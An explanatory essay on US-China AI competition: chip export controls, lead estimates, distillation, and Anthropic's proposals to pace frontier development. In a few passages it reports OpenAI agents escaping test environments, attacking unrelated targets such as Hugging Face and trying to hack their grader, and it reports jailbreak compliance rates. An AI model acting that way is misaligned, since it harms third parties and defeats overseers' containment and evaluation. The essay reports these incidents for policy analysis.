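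In November 2026 Washington tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, which was legal because the controls covered sales but not remote use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced a rule to close that route (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported beforehand that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

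Nvidia also became stricter. Deccan Chronicle reports in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) that the company stopped these sales even where it had American approval. Stepansky (2026) reports in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* that it will also require firms that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations.

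Amodei's claim applies to chip controls that a government enforces well and keeps in place. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government banned one chip, allowed it, allowed a better one, and then restricted access again. A senator deciding whether to rely on chip controls has to consider that record too.

### A large lead in chips and a small one in models

The American lead in chips is very large. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China lacks the most advanced machines for printing chips and can't make enough of the fast memory the chips need. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in all AI computing power at about nine to one. This gap is smaller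 than the one in chip production partly because China also uses many American chips.

Amodei's cost curve gives a rough idea of how long a lead this should give. Suppose both countries know the same methods, neither adds chips, and costs fall fourfold a year. The country with a ninth of the computing power can train a given model once its cost has fallen ninefold, which takes about 19 months. That is close to the middle of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks better policy could secure. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which gives a lead of about 11 months. If costs fell faster or China got more chips, both leads would be shorter.

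The measured gap is smaller than either figure. In October 2026 Parrack put the American research lead at only a few months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Chinese models trailed by 6% on benchmarks in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, but it appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in the result. These percentages don't convert into months. When the best models score near the top of a test, the gap in scores shrinks even if the gap in time stays the same, and a single new release can change the ranking. The estimates in months are a better guide, but rougher.

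### Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied models

Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close because they have talented researchers and get around the controls. It points out that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

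Later evidence suggests that Amodei underestimated smuggling. The Information reports that ties between Nvidia's chief executive and one other person enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. If those sales evaded the controls, they and the Supermicro case together come close to the $10 billion he thought would be hard to hide. AIAIAI.FYI (2026) cites a larger estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has reached China. A modern AI chip draws roughly 1.3 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so this would be about 750,000 to 1.15 million chips. Amodei had thought that even a million might be physically difficult to smuggle.

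The third workaround is distillation, in which a lab sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer may have run long, expensive experiments to get those answers, and the copier gets much of the benefit cheaply. American companies bar Chinese labs from using their models this way, but Anthropic says the labs get in through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

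In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training on American models. Analysts told Fortune that the companies had also progressed by becoming more efficient, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. Distillation is a better explanation for a lab following closely than for one leading, and in June a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents. But Chinese labs probably do depend on American ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, which would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight in this way.

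Anthropic bases its two scenarios for 2028 on this diagnosis. In one, Washington stops the smuggling, the offshore renting and the distillation. China then takes until 2029 or 2030 to match a capability released in 2028, and most of the world runs on American AI. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps open and Chinese models stay a few months behind. China makes up for the lag by putting AI to use faster across its economy and military, and by selling cheap, good-enough systems to poorer countries.

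Anthropic does not include a 2028 scenario in which Washington closes the gaps but Chinese models are still only a few months behind. That could happen if good ideas now matter more than chips.

### Whether chips still decide

Anthropic's chief scientist has supplied the best evidence for that possibility. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Seven months earlier, Anthropic told policymakers that most gains had historically come from "simply using more" computing power. The two statements cover different periods, but they support different policies.

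Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. That takes nowhere near millions of chips. One Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and labs usually get around 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. DeepSeek reportedly had that many chips in January 2025, but some were slower than H100s, so it would have needed longer.

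*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for plans to control AI by monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the largest ones may well have used more.

Chips matter more for experiments than for any single training run, and Kaplan says computing power may still be the most important resource for research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, if two labs have equal labour and one has 3.5 times the computing power, that lab progresses about 1.8 times as fast. Parrack independently gets about 1.9.

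Some discoveries also work best for labs with a lot of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency only 1.1-fold in a small training run but fourfold in a very large one. A Chinese lab that stole such a method would gain less from it than the American lab that invented it.

Chips should help American labs make discoveries faster, but China can cancel much of that advantage by copying what they discover. The surest benefit comes after training, when the models are run. Parrack notes that even if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, which in Amodei's terms would give its "country of geniuses" about nine times the population of China's.

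### Whether controls help Huawei

The main argument that export controls backfire is that they give Chinese chipmakers customers. Huawei and Cambricon had subsidies for years, but Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the restrictions may now be creating the demand that subsidies couldn't. With steady sales, a chipmaker can pay for better designs, and programmers have a reason to write software for its chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure on similar grounds in May 2025. The mechanism is plausible, even though Castellano writes for investors and Huang wanted to sell chips.

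Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still can't make enough. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. China's policy weakens the objection further, because in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed, so Huawei would have gained a protected market even without the controls.

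The objection matters more the later powerful AI arrives, because chip industries take many years to build. If Amodei is right that powerful AI is a year or two away, Huawei can't catch up in time, and the controls may be worthwhile even if they strengthen it in the 2030s. If powerful AI takes another ten or fifteen years, the United States could use up its advantage early and face a China that no longer needs American chips.

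## Whether leading means racing

If the chip controls work and American models pull a year or two ahead of China's, whether that makes anyone safer depends on what American companies and officials do with the extra time and what they did to get it.

### What a lead could buy

A close race tempts companies to cut corners and governments to put off rules. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would remove that pressure. A company that found a dangerous flaw in a new model could spend four months fixing it and still release the model long before any Chinese equivalent. Congress could require outside testing without worrying that China would pull ahead in the meantime.

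Anthropic also thinks American labs are more careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past safeguards. One version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often let anyone download their models, and users can then remove the safeguards.

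These figures are a good reason to want American labs to reach a dangerous capability first. But a lead only delays the point at which a less careful lab builds the same thing. If a Chinese lab releases a model that can help make bioweapons a year after an American lab built one, the extra year helps only if governments used it to prepare.

Anthropic also hopes that a large lead would give Washington leverage in safety talks with Beijing. The history of nuclear arms control suggests the opposite. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union would not accept an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. The two countries signed their first agreement limiting strategic weapons, SALT I, in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up in missiles. A government that is far behind has reason to suspect that any freeze is meant to keep it behind.

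### Rivals at home

A bigger problem is that American labs usually fear each other most. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, a few labs, all of them American, share the frontier. If China were two years behind, Anthropic and OpenAI could still rush to beat each other by a few weeks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI leaders increasingly expected to need a slowdown, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. According to Lawfare, Anthropic likewise expected to pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

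Amodei's answer to this competition is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. But in the second of his pacing essays, he admits that although this approach works best for the company in front, "being ahead also accelerates the field."

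Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad bargain because rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers even those practices woefully inadequate. He also points out that, as Amodei concedes, a company in second place can still raise standards. This is a strong reply because it means Anthropic would lose only some of its influence by slowing down. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

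### The case for following

If being ahead speeds everyone up, a country might do better to let someone else go first. Following is also cheaper. Anthropic complains that distillation gives Chinese labs near-frontier ability at a fraction of the cost. Those labs have stayed within months of American ones even though China has about a ninth of America's AI computing power. If the United States followed China instead, it would have about nine times China's computing power, so it should be able to stay even closer. It could also download many Chinese models, although Anthropic says Chinese labs have begun to keep their best ones private.

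The leading lab also encounters dangers first. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems, and the company has since notified more than 100 organizations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lab a few months behind could read the published investigations and fix its own test environments before it trained anything as capable.

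The country that invents a technology also does not always gain the most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have overtaken their rivals more by spreading major technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. In Anthropic's own unfavourable scenario, China has slightly weaker models but gains on democracies because it puts AI to use faster.

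However, following protects a country from the leader's mistakes only if the harm doesn't spread. One of the targets OpenAI's agents attacked was Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. If a Chinese lab lost control of a much more capable system, Americans would be in danger too. And if the United States chose to follow, China would lead, and its labs publish less about their safety tests than American labs do.

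The lab leaders' main answer is Amodei's argument for a unipolar world, that self-improving AI could make a short delay permanent. Faster progress would also make a gap matter more, even if it stayed the same in months. If AI progress became five times as fast, being four months behind would be like being 20 months behind now.

The lab leaders are right only if AI speeds up discovery more than it speeds up copying, and whoever leads can keep its best models and methods from leaking. A company could reduce leaks by using its strongest model only internally, where outsiders can't collect its answers. The case for following is stronger if methods keep spreading through papers, departing staff and theft, or if a shortage of chips for experiments holds back even very clever AI researchers. Amodei says AI-driven progress took off only around the summer of 2026, so the lead of a few months that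 Parrack reported in October doesn't settle the question. A government that chose to follow might have no way to catch up if the lab leaders turned out to be right.

### Why Amodei decided to slow down

Self-improving AI is also one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. On 12 September, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that it was time to slow down.

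His first concern was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thought this could happen faster than people could learn to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

His second was the attack on Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same bad aims could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier lab to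 act as if the incident had been its own, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei saw little sense in calls for a pause in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive or plan well enough for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI might go wrong, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, he thinks they could greatly reduce the danger.

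### Evaluators, checkpoints and treaties

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can inspect how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, summarizes the terms: the evaluators may publish without Anthropic's editorial control, the company may remove material only for reasons such as security or confidentiality, and the evaluators may say publicly when a removal mattered.

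Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that evaluators can't force a company to do anything, but they can still stop it from hiding what it does. Any agreement to slow down will also need someone to check that the companies are keeping it.

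The second step is coordination among democracies. Amodei wants both regulation of every American frontier lab, so that none loses out by being careful, and voluntary industry standards. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, so he suggests government mediation and an antitrust waiver. He would set the pace through capability "checkpoints". If a model could break out of common sandboxes, the sealed environments in which labs test AI, its developer would need certification of certain alignment properties before releasing it.

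He thinks companies could more easily get around limits on training compute or their internal use of AI. Anthropic's later disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fairly little compute supports him on compute limits. But a checkpoint before release may come too late, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing them.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Parekh reports four possible agreements with Beijing, in rising order of difficulty:

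- A ban on using AI to make bioweapons, which Amodei considers feasible.
- Testing before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce.
- A speed limit on self-improving AI, modelled on the SALT treaties, which he puts just on the edge of possibility.
- A full pause, which he thinks unlikely any time soon.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing at their talks that month. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington made this modest progress without the commanding lead that Anthropic thinks would make such talks more productive.

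### How much time the lead allows

Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Bauschard quotes him as warning that if American companies slowed by more, Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" and, if they got through safely, could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore calls for both caution and a larger lead. He asks Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling, remote access, distillation and the theft of models.

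In principle, a country that is ahead can slow down and still lead, by using up only part of its lead. But Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, and the United States is only a few months ahead. It could get the time from the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes better policy would secure, or from an agreement with China, but it has neither yet. If American labs used up their lead by waiting four months, they might then be level with Chinese labs, in the kind of close race that Anthropic says makes everyone careless.

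The lead may allow more caution than this suggests, because a slowdown in the United States would also slow the Chinese labs that copy American models. Parrack argues that America can also use its larger lead in compute. If a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, it could match all the compute that lab might use for research with under 30% of its own. If it used twice as much for research as the Chinese lab, Parrack's estimates imply that it would progress about 1.4 times as fast and still have more than 40% of its compute left for safety, security and customers. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might reduce overall speed only slightly, because labs would lose less time to accidents.

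That is a good answer to the fear that any slowdown would give China the lead, but it works only if American labs also stop China from taking their methods. Parrack says they are not on track to do this against a determined state. Time spent on security would therefore use up some of the lead but also help protect it.

### A law and a six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which aim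 to slow or restrain China.

The speed limit complicates the case for leading. Anthropic expects an American lead to become durable because AI will increasingly do AI research, and Amodei now wants to limit that process. If China accepted a similar limit, a short lead would be less likely to become permanent, so following would look safer. If only the United States accepted it, the advantage might compound for China instead. Amodei's domestic law therefore depends on either an international agreement, which he considers barely possible, or the export controls holding China back enough to compensate.

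Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

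Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, presumably because Anthropic's other research and all the work at other labs would continue. Anthropic had previously expected to pause only if its competitors did, so the delay is evidence that a leading company will give up some time for safety, but also that one company can achieve little alone.

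### The replies

Altman agreed on the day the first essay was published. According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI had for weeks been discussing the need to pace the frontier and would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of outside assessors, though it can remove confidential information from their reports and request delays. The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call. Two days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken against slowing down.

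Governments were less receptive. Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Trump had shown no interest and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thought Trump's instincts were right.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's plan as fearmongering, and its commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Leicht and Singer think China's position could change if its companies begin to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Xiang's objection would still apply, because Amodei is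 asking China to accept limits while trying to deny it the chips to catch up.

Other critics accept the need to slow down but don't want AI companies to decide how. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic went public on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the training delay. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of labs and governments. Before the pacing essays, the Toda Peace Institute had already argued that a coalition of democracies was too narrow, and proposed an international body, working with the United Nations, that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. These proposals address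 the conflict of interest Karpf describes, but someone would still have to make the US and Chinese governments comply.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could provide. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

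Pausing first would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether Beijing would agree. If the lead were only a few months, the negotiators would have to finish quickly or accept that China might catch up. Lifland's plan makes sense if alignment needs many years, because an American lead of even two years would then run out long before the work was done. If Amodei is right that one or two years of careful research could be enough, the pause could give up a lead the United States might have used to do the work safely.
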